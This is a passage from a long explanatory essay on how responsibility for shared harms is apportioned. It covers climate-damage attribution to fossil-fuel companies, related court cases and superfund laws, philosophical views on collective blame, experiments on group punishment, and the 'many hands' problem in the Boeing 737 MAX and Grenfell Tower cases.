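1. They run a simple climate model called FaIR with the world's actual emissions, then run it again without the company's carbon dioxide and methane. They do this 1,001 times with different plausible settings. On average, Chevron accounts for about 0.025 °C of the warming of more than 1 °C by 2020.
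2. They convert the change in global temperature into a change in the five hottest days of the year in each state or province. The conversion comes from 80 runs of larger climate models. ExxonMobil's emissions made those days 0.036 °C hotter on average.
3. They convert the extra heat into lost income, using the relationship between hot days and economic growth from 1979 to 2016. In the tropics, each extra degree on the hottest days costs more than one percentage point of growth. Cooler places lose little, and some gain. Because economies tend to recover within two or three years, no single heatwave does permanent damage in the model.
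4. They add up the difference between the world with the company's emissions and the world without them. They repeat the whole calculation 10,000 times to see how far the uncertainties at each step could move the answer.

| Emissions removed | Lost income (trillions of 2020 dollars) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| All 111 companies | 28 | 12–49 |
| Saudi Aramco | 2.05 | 0.85–3.64 |
| Gazprom | 2.00 | 0.83–3.55 |
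| Chevron | 1.98 | 0.79–3.57 |
| ExxonMobil | 1.91 | 0.77–3.43 |
| BP | 1.45 | 0.59–2.60 |

The ranges are wide, and the loss attributed to Chevron could be anywhere from $791 billion to $3.6 trillion. Much of the uncertainty is about how the climate responds to carbon and how economies respond to heat, and errors in either would shift every company's figure in the same direction. The companies' shares relative to one another are therefore probably much more certain than the dollar amounts. Even the 99% ranges for these five companies exclude zero, which is far more certainty than a civil court usually requires.

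Estimates for a single heatwave are less certain. Chevron's estimated share of the losses from the 2012 American heatwave is $28.8 billion, with a range of $4 billion to $61 billion. For the 2010 Russian heatwave, its estimated share is $2.8 billion, but the range runs from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. The method also applies an average relationship between heat and income to one place in one year, which is less reliable than applying it to the whole world over thirty years.

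Estimated damage depends on when carbon was emitted as well as how much. Saudi Aramco has emitted about 26% more carbon dioxide than ExxonMobil since 1920, but its estimated damage is only 7% higher. Aramco emitted much of its carbon recently, and a tonne released in 2018 had only two years to do damage before the study's period ended.

A court would also have to decide when to start counting emissions. Callahan and Mankin consider a hypothetical emitter responsible for 5% of the world's emissions. If counting starts in 1850, it caused $4.2 trillion of damage. The figure falls to $3.3 trillion if counting starts in 1977, when ExxonMobil first successfully projected warming, and to $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, around the time scientists reached a consensus. Someone who sees the payment as compensation for harm will prefer the first figure. If liability depends on fault, the later dates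 are easier to defend, because a company in 1900 could hardly have known the harm its coal would cause.

### Do the shares add up?

Leave-one-out estimates need not add up to the total. In the variant of the reservoir case, they add up to zero.

Callahan and Mankin estimate a group's damage by removing all its members' emissions at once and running the model again. They don't describe any method of rescaling the companies' separate figures to match a total, but their results suggest that rescaling would make little difference. The separate figures for the five companies in the table add up to $9.4 trillion, and removing all five together gives about $9 trillion. They also removed different percentages of the world's emissions without naming any emitter. Each percentage point of emissions since 1850 added about $834 billion in damage, and the results lay close to a straight line.

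Quilcaille and colleagues tackled the harder problem of estimating how much each producer had raised the chance of particular heatwaves. They began with 226 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 from an international disaster database and discarded 13 that failed statistical checks. They found that climate change had made all the remaining 213 hotter and more likely. Of the 1.30 °C of warming by 2023, they attributed 0.67 °C to the 180 producers, and half of that to the 14 largest. The other 0.63 °C comes from sources such as farming, land clearing, other gases and fossil fuels missing from the producer database.

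Warming can be divided among emitters fairly neatly, but the chance of a heatwave can't, because each extra bit of warming can raise the chance by more than the last. Suppose the yearly chance of a heatwave is 1% without two companies' emissions, 2% with either company's alone and 5% with both. Removing either company's emissions lowers the chance from 5% to 2%, so each company's share is 3 points. Those shares total 6 points, although the companies together added only 4. If each share is instead measured by adding that company's emissions to the 1% case, each is 1 point and the total is only 2.

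Quilcaille and colleagues calculate each producer's contribution as if it were the first to join and as if it were the last, then average the two figures. In the example, each company gets 2 points, which add up to the correct total. This average equals the Shapley value when there are two companies, but only approximates it when there are 180, because it leaves out all the positions between first and last.

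They then checked the shortcut by adding up all the contributions for each heatwave and comparing the sum with the total chance. The two matched, within the margin of error, for every event except a 2022 heatwave in Cyprus, which they dropped.

The shortcut works well for heat but would fail at the reservoir. Removing A's poison saves the town $120 million, while A's poison alone does no damage, so A's average is $60 million. B and C each get zero on both measures, so half the loss would be assigned to no one.

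### Small producers and large multiples

According to Quilcaille and colleagues, emissions from even the smallest producer in the heatwave study, a Russian coal company called Elgaugol, made 16 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely.

The figure for Elgaugol depends on how rare the heatwaves used to be, so it doesn't show that Elgaugol was decisive. Suppose a heatwave had a one in a billion chance of happening each year before industrialisation and has a one in a hundred chance today. A company responsible for a thousandth of the increase adds a chance of one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original chance. Yet without that company the heatwave would be only 0.1% less likely than it is now.

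The paper concludes that Elgaugol's emissions alone would have made these heatwaves possible, but its method can't show this. Even the calculation that leaves out every other listed producer starts from a climate already warmed by everyone outside the database, so it doesn't test what Elgaugol's emissions would have done in a pre-industrial climate. A court comparing producers would do better to use their shares of the increase than these multiples.

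The study has other gaps, several of which it acknowledges. Only nine of the original 226 heatwaves were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, largely because many heatwaves there go unreported. Burning fossil fuels also releases particles that cool the air. Counting this cooling would reduce the industry's contribution by about 10%, but nobody can yet trace the particles to specific companies. The study also covers only the temperature and probability of heatwaves, so it doesn't estimate the harm in money.

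### Compared with which world?

If Chevron had never drilled for oil, other companies would have replaced some of its output. Callahan and Mankin hold the oil market constant, so their calculation removes Chevron's emissions without replacing any of them. They note that this could also represent a world in which Chevron sold the same fuel but captured the carbon.

The objection doesn't affect the estimate of how much harm Chevron's carbon did, but it matters a great deal to how much better off the world would have been if Chevron had behaved properly. As with the steam train and its missing spark arrester, that depends on what the company did wrong. If its fault was to sell oil at all, the right comparison is with a world without any of its emissions. If its fault was to mislead the public, the right comparison is with a company that sold oil honestly. Some customers would have bought that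 oil anyway, but neither study estimates how many.

A similar difficulty is that Callahan and Mankin don't subtract the benefits of fossil fuels from the damage, though they accept that these fuels produced immense prosperity. They reply that customers have already paid the companies for those benefits, and that the worst losses fall on poor tropical countries that benefited least. This reply is convincing for a farmer in a hot country who has hardly used any oil, but less so for a rich American county.

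### Why carbon is easier than most shared harms

Despite these disputes, responsibility for climate damage is unusually easy to apportion. The main input is carbon dioxide, and a tonne of it has the same effect on the climate wherever it came from. Methane complicates this a little, but the models can handle both gases. Records of producers' sales go back more than a century, partly because companies had to report them to regulators.

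Global temperature rises nearly in proportion to total emissions, and local heat rises nearly in proportion to global temperature. Removing one company's emissions would therefore reduce heat by about the same amount whether or not the other companies had emitted. A court could reasonably treat worldwide heat damage as roughly divisible and charge each company for its own part, which would avoid most of the argument over joint and several liability.

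Carbon also differs from the drug DES in that every large emitter's carbon is in the air above every victim.

The straight-line relationship may not hold for other hazards. Quilcaille and colleagues warn that extreme rainfall may respond differently from heat. Individual losses can also have thresholds even if total global losses don't. A family whose house stands behind a flood wall, for example, is in much the same position as the town with the reservoir, because the wall either holds or fails.

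### A Peruvian house and a German power company

The best-known attempt to use a company's share of emissions in court is a Peruvian farmer's lawsuit against RWE, a German power company that has never operated in Peru. Saúl Luciano Lliuya owns a house in Huaraz, below a lake that has grown as the glacier above it melts. He sued in 2015, arguing that RWE had produced 0.47% of the world's industrial emissions, a figure from Heede's research, and should pay the same share of the cost of protecting his home from a flood. That came to about €17,000. He later reduced the share to 0.38%.

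In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm accepted that German property law could, in principle, require a large emitter to pay its share of such costs, even if the threatened property was on another continent and many others had contributed to the danger. But the court dismissed the claim because its experts put the chance of a flood reaching the house within the next thirty years at about 1%, which it thought too low to count as a real threat to the property.

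Lliuya therefore lost because the danger to his house was too small, not because RWE's share was. The case helps later claimants on the principle, but no court ordered RWE to pay anything, so it shows little about how well such a share would withstand challenge if a payment depended on it.

### American courts and the limits of state law

In the United States, the argument has mostly been about whether states may divide the cost of climate damage at all. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy in 2018. They allege that the companies hid or misrepresented the effects of their products, and that this increased demand for fossil fuels and added to climate damage in Colorado. In May 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court voted five to two to let the suit continue.

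The companies appealed to the United States Supreme Court, which heard the case on 5 October 2026. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* (2026) explains that the outcome may depend on how the justices describe the suit. If it is about deception that injured people in Colorado, there is a strong case for applying Colorado law. If it is about worldwide pollution, the Court's earlier decisions limit what a state can do about emissions that begin elsewhere. Aspen Public Radio's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the federal government, which supports the companies, objected that anyone injured in Colorado could then "sue all of the oil producers for their conduct everywhere".

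The Court may not answer that question. Several justices doubted whether they had jurisdiction yet, because the Colorado courts haven't finished with the case. Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn, so the Court could also tie, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place (Random Lengths News, *Oil Companies Ask Supreme Court For Get-Out-Of-Jail-Free Card*, 2026). The decision was still pending on 20 November 2026, when *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026) called it "forthcoming". Nobody has yet determined how much either company would owe.

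### The climate superfund acts

Vermont and New York tried to avoid lawsuits over individual injuries by passing laws that charge producers. They modelled these "climate superfund" acts on the federal Superfund statute.

New York's act covered companies responsible for more than one billion tons of emissions worldwide between 2000 and 2024, including emissions from the fuel they sold. Together they would pay $75 billion over 25 years towards projects such as better storm drains, with each company paying in proportion to its share of their combined emissions. If together the companies had emitted 200 billion tons, one responsible for 10 billion tons would owe 5%, or $3.75 billion. Liability was strict, so a company would owe its share whether or not it had misled anyone.

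Vermont's act, the first of its kind, uses the same threshold but counts emissions starting in 1995. It doesn't set a total in advance, but leaves the state treasurer to calculate what those emissions have cost Vermont.

Shares of emissions are much simpler to calculate than leave-one-out estimates, and the two should give similar results over the same period because the response to carbon is nearly linear. The threshold is cruder, since in the example a company just above one billion tons would owe about $375 million, while one just below would owe nothing. The threshold may be a sensible way to avoid pursuing hundreds of small producers, but it is not based on how much harm each company did.

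Two federal judges have blocked New York's act, one on 31 August 2026 and the other on 23 September. Both held that the federal Clean Air Act does not allow a state to charge companies for emissions around the world, and that charging for foreign emissions interferes with foreign policy. Both rejected New York's argument that it was only collecting money for past emissions, not regulating future ones. According to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026), Vermont's law remains in effect while a challenge to it continues.

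Neither judge ruled on whether the formula was fair. According to Mondaq's *U.S. District Court Strikes New York Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026), the challengers in the first case also argued that the act denied them due process and imposed an excessive fine, but the judge did not need to decide those claims. The rulings are strong evidence that an American state may lack the power to divide the costs of climate damage, but they reveal almost nothing about whether the formula divided them correctly.

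### Several responsible states

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, issued a non-binding advisory opinion in July 2025. It said that a state that breaches its duties to protect the climate may owe reparation to the states it injures.

The Court rejected some governments' argument that too many countries contribute to the harm for any one of them to be responsible. It said that science can establish each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present, and that an injured state can bring a claim against one responsible state without pursuing all the others. The injured state must still show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and its own loss. The Court thought this would be harder to show than in a case of local pollution, but not impossible.

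The opinion gives no formula for dividing compensation, and shares of emissions alone wouldn't be enough to produce one. In the Court's view, the wrong is the breach of a duty, such as failing to take proper care to limit emissions, rather than the emissions themselves. A country could have produced a large share of the world's carbon emissions but breached its duties for only a small part of them. Working out what it owes would require an estimate of how much less it would have emitted if it had followed the law.

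## Does blame shrink when more people share it?

Companies' shares of global warming should add up to the total, because no two companies emitted the same tonne of carbon. Shares of blame may not have to add up to anything. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who does harm with others is less responsible for it than someone who does the same harm alone.

Suppose Dana pushes a stranger's empty $30,000 car off a cliff. Ten other people push a heavier car of the same value off a cliff, and it takes all ten to move it. Nobody pressured anyone to join in. Each of the ten pushes as hard as Dana and wants the car destroyed as much as she does. Each might be as responsible as Dana, or only a tenth as responsible.

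### Full responsibility for everyone

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick rejected the idea of dividing responsibility. He argued that responsibility isn't like a bucket that empties as people draw from it. If one of the ten is fully responsible for the car, the other nine can be too.

Michael Zimmerman defended this view at more length in "Sharing Responsibility" (1985). He thought that talk of sharing responsibility misleads people into imagining a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. His main argument was that every act depends on circumstances to have its effect. Dana's push worked only because the handbrake was off, the ground was firm and there was no fence. Each of the ten pushes depended on those same conditions and on the other nine pushes. Zimmerman saw no reason why a person should be less responsible because some of the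 conditions were other people's acts.

*Who Is Responsible* (2023) considers the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. If that excuse worked, criminals could escape blame by recruiting one more accomplice than they needed. For example, if ten people were enough to push a car over and an eleventh joined them, each could truthfully say that the car would have gone over without them. The paper concludes that every participant is fully and equally responsible.

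This is a convincing reply to someone who denies any responsibility, but less so to someone who accepts an eleventh of it, because equal shares still give everyone some blame. Yet if blame shrank in proportion to the number of people sharing it, Dana could have cut hers by 90% by persuading nine friends to help. That is hard to believe, because she would have done the same damage and also led nine other people into doing wrong.

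### Responsibility in proportion to contribution

On the rival view, a person's responsibility depends on how much she contributed to the outcome. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, starts from the example of lifting a heavy dictionary onto a shelf. If you lift it alone, you cause the whole result, but if a friend helps, each of you causes part of it. Likewise, each of the ten supplied only a tenth of the push. Narveson (2002), in *Collective Responsibility*, also thinks it rational to judge people in proportion to their share in producing the consequences.

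Defenders of the contribution view can answer Zimmerman by saying that the handbrake and the firm ground, on which the push also depended, are background conditions, whereas the nine other pushes are causes. This fits how people ordinarily talk, since when we judge responsibility we usually take what is normal for granted and look for what departed from it. But it makes the measurement of contributions depend partly on moral expectations. Bernstein similarly worries that theories of causation that include human norms fit our moral intuitions partly because those intuitions are built into them.

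Someone can hold the contribution view without believing that responsibility is a fixed total to be divided. Suppose a faulty winch had started by accident and supplied nine-tenths of the push, while one person supplied the rest. That person would have contributed a tenth, as before, but nobody would be responsible for the other nine-tenths. So the shares of responsibility needn't add up to a whole on this view either. A person's share is smaller because they contributed less, whether the rest came from people or from a machine.

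### How much is a contribution?

Bernstein compares two shootings to show how hard it is to measure a contribution. In one, two assassins who don't know about each other shoot a victim at the same time, and either bullet alone would have killed him. In the other, the victim is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit him. She asks whether each assassin is more responsible in the first case or the second.

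If causing something means supplying what produced it, each assassin contributed more in the first case, because each supplied enough to kill the victim. Each contributed more in the second case if causing means making a difference, since either could have saved the victim by not firing. Bernstein supports the second reading with an example in which five soldiers must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at a group of children, and one soldier alone saves the children by refusing.

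The car example raises the same problem. Suppose the car had stood on a slope so steep that any one of the ten people could have pushed it over alone. Chockler and Halpern's measure of how close an act came to being decisive would then give each person a score of one tenth, compared with a full 1 when all ten are needed. Measuring what each person supplied gives the opposite results.

| How responsible is each of the ten? | All ten needed | Any one enough |
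|---|---|---|
| Full responsibility for everyone | 1 | 1 |
| By how much of a sufficient push each supplied | 1/10 | 1 |
| By how close each was to being decisive | 1 | 1/10 |

Bernstein thinks we use both readings when we judge people and have no principled rule for deciding which to apply. Physical force doesn't determine each person's share of responsibility either. If two button presses launch a weapon, a soldier who dances on her button uses more energy than one who presses it normally, but she isn't more responsible for the launch.

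In another of Bernstein's examples, a man called Joe owes $800 in rent. Two friends owe him $300 each and two others owe him $500 each. None of them pays, and he becomes homeless. Bernstein thinks the friends who owed $500 are more responsible, but that no leading theory of causation explains why. The Shapley value does at least rank them in that order. Joe can't pay his rent if both of the $500 debts go unpaid, or if any three of the four do, so each friend who owed $500 gets a third of the responsibility and each who owed $300 gets a sixth. Like any other Shapley shares, these depend on the same choices about parties and comparisons, so they are better suited to dividing costs than to measuring guilt.

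Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, objects to the assumption behind all such measurements, that causation comes in degrees. She notes that some philosophers use it to explain why soldiers may attack other soldiers but not civilians, whose causal contributions to an unjust war are typically very small. If causation doesn't come in degrees, that explanation fails. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends the assumption. He points out that we often ask, for example, which of two factories contributed more to polluting a river.

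Asking which factory released more waste is sensible, but the answer doesn't settle whether causation has degrees. People can agree that A released 50 units into the reservoir and C released 20 without agreeing that A was two and a half times as much of a cause. A court can divide the bill by units of waste even if philosophers never settle that question.

### The trapped miners

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) used a series of imaginary rescues to attack a related idea, which he called the "share-of-the-total" view. On this view, if several people produce a benefit together, each has produced an equal part of it. In the first rescue, 100 miners are trapped by rising water. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and save all the miners. You and four other people can help, but you could instead go elsewhere and save ten other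 lives on your own.

If all five of you stand on the platform, your share of the 100 lives saved is 20. That is more than the ten you could save elsewhere, so on the share-of-the-total view, you should stay with the miners. But the other four could save all 100 without you, so if you stay, ten people die unnecessarily.

One could repair the view by subtracting from your share the amount by which you reduce the others' shares. Without you, each of the four would have saved 25 lives instead of 20. You therefore reduce their shares by five each, or 20 in all, and your net contribution is zero. The repaired view correctly implies that you should save the other ten people.

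But the repaired view fails in a second rescue, where saving 100 miners takes all four of the people who can help. You are one of the four, and you could instead save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the miners is 25, so on the repaired view, you should leave and save the 50, even though all 100 miners would then die. The right answer requires also counting the 75 lives that the other three could not have saved without you. Your contribution is then 100, and so is that of each of the others.

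The four contributions add up to 400 lives, although only 100 people were in danger. Parfit doesn't think this is a problem, because each person saves 100 lives with the help of the others. He concludes that people deciding how to do the most good should compare what would happen if they acted and if they didn't.

The argument is also a reason not to use Shapley shares to decide what to do. Each person's share would be 20 lives in the first rescue and 25 in the second, so relying on the shares would lead to the wrong choice both times. But the argument doesn't show how to divide a reward among the rescuers afterwards, or a bill among people who did harm. Four people can't each receive all of a $100,000 reward, even if each of them was necessary.

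Comparing outcomes with and without one person runs into a familiar problem when either of two acts would have caused the harm alone. Parfit imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment and that either shot would have killed him. Neither made any difference, so by his definition neither harmed him. To avoid the absurd conclusion that neither acted wrongly, he adds that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

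Parfit then has to say who belongs to the set. If X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, Parfit would have lived, but Astaire had nothing to do with the death. Parfit therefore picks the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which is X and Y.

There may be no single smallest group. Parfit recognises this in a third rescue example, where five people stand on a platform that needs only four. Suppose any six of the ten people could have pushed the car over. At least five would have had to stop to prevent its fall, and there are 252 different groups of five. The NESS test avoids this problem because each of the ten belongs to many groups of six that could have pushed the car over.

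Parfit's added principle also covers benefits. Someone might use it to argue that the fifth rescuer should stay with the miners after all, as part of a group that together saves 100 people. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) defends a version of Parfit's claim but describes a related criticism by the philosopher Eggleston. He argues that the principle commits Parfit to accepting that mere participation can matter morally, which conflicts with Parfit's reasons for rejecting the share-of-the-total view. The criticism is a reason to be cautious about using participation to decide where help is needed, but it is much less troubling when we judge people who knowingly joined in doing harm.

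### The car, the blame and the bill

Much of the dispute is easier to resolve once we separate what a person is responsible for, how much blame she deserves and how much she owes.

The ten destroyed the car together, rather than each destroying a tenth of it. If the owner asks any of them to explain, that person has to answer for the loss of the whole car, even though the others do too. The full-responsibility view is strongest here, and it doesn't require pretending that each of the ten acted alone.

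Blame depends largely on what people knew, what they intended and what choices they had. Dana and the ten knew and intended the same things. When all ten are needed, each of them can also save the car by refusing to push, just as Dana can, so it is hard to see why any of them should be less to blame than she is. Someone who planned the act may deserve more blame than the rest, and someone who joined in out of fear may deserve less, but adding another willing pusher doesn't change those differences between people.

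If we measured blame by contribution, the result could depend on something nobody checked. Suppose the ten don't know whether the slope is steep enough for one person to push the car over. Each would be a tenth responsible if it isn't and fully responsible if it is. Bernstein calls this "proportionality luck" and thinks it follows naturally from making responsibility proportionate to contribution. She compares it with the luck of a careless driver who happens to meet a pedestrian. But that driver has killed someone, while an equally careless driver who meets nobody hasn't. The ten have destroyed the same car either way, so the slope seems a poor reason to blame them ten times as much.

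Compensation is different, and the contribution view is strongest there, because the owner lost only $30,000. If each of the ten paid as much as Dana, the owner would receive $300,000. An equal split would be $3,000 each, even if one person had to pay the full amount first under joint and several liability.

Fines needn't be divided the way compensation is. If Dana deserves a $5,000 fine as punishment, on top of paying compensation, each of the ten may deserve the same fine. Dana would then pay $35,000 in all and each of the ten would pay $8,000, with the whole difference due to compensation.

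Tort law usually makes a defendant liable for all of a loss or none of it. Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, argues that defendants should instead be liable to the victim only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss. He bases this on justice between wrongdoer and victim, not on making people more careful.

Kaiserman uses probabilities to measure how much each cause contributed. In one worked example, he supposes figures of 0.9 and 0.2 for two causes and divides each by their total, 1.1, to get shares of about 0.82 and 0.18. Ten people who pushed equally would each get a tenth, by symmetry.

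If the owner could find only three of them, she would then recover $9,000 and lose the other $21,000, just as the town loses A's share under several liability. That seems harsh, since all three wanted to destroy her whole car.

### How people judge groups

Experiments suggest that most people assign each person less punishment for a harm when several people cause it, but not for a failed attempt. In *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* (2022), Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues asked 1,002 Americans to read four short stories. In one, a woman notices that a climbing harness may be faulty but straps a friend into it, and the friend falls to her death. The stories covered every combination of whether the person had bad intentions and whether someone died. Some participants read about a person acting alone, and others about the same person acting with two companions. All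 participants rated how much punishment that person deserved, from 1 to 7.

The odds of a harsher rating were about 1.8 times as high for someone who acted alone as for a member of a group when the killing was intentional, and about 1.5 times as high when the death was accidental. For failed attempts to kill, there was no significant difference. Unexpectedly, when nobody meant or did any harm, participants rated people in groups more harshly than individuals.

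A second experiment, with 752 people in the United States and Britain, compared harms such as a broken leg with offences that had no victim, such as disrespecting the dead. Acting in a group reduced punishment much less when there was no victim, and a further experiment with 479 people had the same result. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that people see each member of a group as less of a cause of the harm. The evidence for that explanation is fairly good, but a rating scale can't show whether people think each of three killers deserves a third of the punishment. In earlier research, judges seemed to sentence lone offenders more harshly than group offenders, but a follow-up experiment with imaginary robberies didn't confirm this.

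Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun asked about shares more directly in their 2011 article, "Responsibility is divisible by two, but not by three or four". People tended to divide 100% of the responsibility between two partners, but gave the members of larger groups shares that added up to more than 100%. People therefore don't consistently treat responsibility as a fixed pie, nor do they consistently hold everyone fully responsible.

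People also pay attention to how much each member mattered. In 2013, the psychologists David Lagnado, Tobias Gerstenberg and Ro'i Zultan extended Chockler and Halpern's measure by distinguishing how close a person came to changing the result from how important that person seemed to the group's success before anyone acted. In their experiment, both factors increased the responsibility people assigned. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) found in *If not me, then who?* that people hold someone more responsible when that person would have been harder to replace.

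These findings can help lawyers predict how a jury might react to the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing, but they can't show that the excuse is good, because most people may be making the same mistake. They can also weaken a philosophical argument that relies only on intuition. For example, Bernstein mentions a case in which 100 assassins press buttons, any one of which would kill the victim, and many people feel that the large number makes each assassin less responsible. If people give each cause less weight whenever there are others, that habit might explain the feeling even if every assassin were fully responsible.

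Being in a group can also change how people behave. Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech published an experiment in 2020 in which people chose between receiving money and saving mice that would otherwise be killed. Some decided alone about one mouse, while others decided in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if even one member took the money. People in groups were more likely to choose the money, largely because they thought their own decision was less likely to matter.

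That belief could be correct. If each of the other seven has an even chance of taking the money, all seven will refuse only once in 128 times. One person's refusal then saves an average of one-sixteenth of a mouse, compared with one whole mouse for someone deciding alone. But if each of the others has a 90% chance of refusing, all seven will refuse about 48% of the time, and one more refusal saves an average of 3.8 mice. A member of that group has a stronger reason to refuse than someone acting alone, even though the group is the same size as the first.

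## Who is responsible when a large organisation's work fails?

Unlike the ten people who pushed the car off the cliff, people in a large organisation often don't know what they are contributing to, because each of them handles only a small part of the work. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

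Thompson thought that people give up on individual responsibility too early. On his account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he uses these conditions to reject some common excuses. An oil executive can't plead ignorance merely because he didn't foresee which safety check his drilling team would skip. If the company rewards speed, he should have known that somebody would probably skip one. An official who says she had no choice usually means that she didn't choose her options, but she still chose between them.

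The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. As Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) recount, she described three further barriers to accountability: developers treat software errors as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

### The seal and the temperature

In a 2015 book, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart gave the problem a stricter definition, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes. They say the problem arises when a group can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome but none of its members can. A member might escape responsibility because she didn't know enough, had too little control or did nothing wrong.

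Suppose firm A keeps its poison in a tank at 50 °C. Rosa replaces the tank's seal with a cheaper one that fails above 60 °C. In the same week, Sam raises the temperature to 70 °C, which the old seal could have withstood. Each checks the change against the tank's existing specification and gets approval from a different manager. The seal fails, and the poison reaches the reservoir.

Rosa knew the seal's limit but not the new temperature, and Sam knew the temperature but not the limit. Either could have prevented the leak, but neither had any reason to think there would be one. The firm had both facts in its files and could easily have compared them. It therefore seems fair to blame firm A, but not Rosa or Sam.

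If a chief engineer set up the two separate approval routes and should have expected them to produce clashes, she is at fault for the procedure, and the gap in responsibility closes. If the procedure also looked reasonable to everyone who shaped it, it is harder to say what the firm itself did wrong. One possible answer is that we can expect more of a firm than of any one employee because it can pool what they all know, though only if somebody arranges this. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that claims of a shortfall in individual responsibility are "too quick". The example supports them to some extent, since the gap depends on nobody having had a duty to look at both changes.

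van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, argue that whether a gap matters depends on why we are assigning responsibility. If the town only wants compensation, firm A can pay and the gap does no harm. If the purpose is to prevent another leak, the gap is dangerous until somebody has the job of comparing changes to the tank.

Thompson thinks part of the problem remains even after we have identified everyone who made a mistake, because the harm is so much larger than all their faults put together. But this is only a problem if blame has to match the size of the harm. A small lapse can kill hundreds of people and still be a small lapse, in which case the mistakes we have identified already account for all the blame.

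### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an old Boeing airliner, with larger engines that changed how the plane handled. Boeing compensated with flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS pushed it down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

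Many people at Boeing knew part of the danger. The US House transport committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated unexpectedly, and that he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the company kept a design that relied on one. In 2016, Boeing made the software more powerful and extended its use from rare high-speed manoeuvres to flight at lower speeds.

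Mark Forkner, the plane's chief technical pilot, dealt with the officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) who decided what training pilots needed. In March 2016 he asked them to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. That November he noticed in a simulator that the software was working at low speeds, and he told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Boeing also had money at stake, because it had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

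Knowledge was divided inside the FAA too. The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's test-flight staff had known about the change to MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they had not.

Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the first crash. These included Boeing's design, information missing from the manual, a sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly, and an incomplete report by the crew who had flown the plane the day before. The House committee blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, its managers for a lack of openness, and the FAA for grossly insufficient oversight.

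The criminal case was much narrower. According to the federal appeals court ruling *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (Fifth Circuit, 2026), the Department of Justice charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the government. The department alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts charged, and the department agreed to postpone the prosecution. The agreement cost Boeing more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines.

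Forkner was the only individual to face criminal charges over the plane. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the software change and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run a proper fraud-prevention programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve the deal. A year later the department offered not to prosecute. Fortune (2025) reports that in return Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families and safety measures, and that the deal let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant.

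O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, even though he wrote that the families' lawyers were right that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to FlightGlobal. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge, partly because it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. Boeing therefore avoided a conviction for conduct it had admitted.

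This looks like the gap that van de Poel and his co-authors define, since the company accepted responsibility and no individual did. But the jury decided only whether prosecutors had proved that Forkner committed fraud, not whether he or anyone else had behaved badly, and nobody stood trial for the deaths. People at Boeing who knew about the ten-second response and did nothing to correct the four-second assumption had enough knowledge to deserve some blame. The case is better evidence that individuals in a large company are hard to convict than that no individual was at fault.

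### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire in Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people. It spread quickly because a recent refurbishment had covered the building in combustible panels. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found systematic dishonesty among the companies that made and sold the panels and insulation. It also found that each firm working on the tower had relied on someone else to make sure the walls were safe.

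The architect, Studio E, did not recognise that the panels were dangerous. The fire engineers, Exova, never finished their safety strategy for the refurbished building. Harley, which designed and installed the cladding, seems to have thought it didn't need to worry much about fire because others on the project and the local council's building inspectors would check the design. The inspectors didn't check it properly, and the main contractor, Rydon, failed to make clear who was responsible for what.

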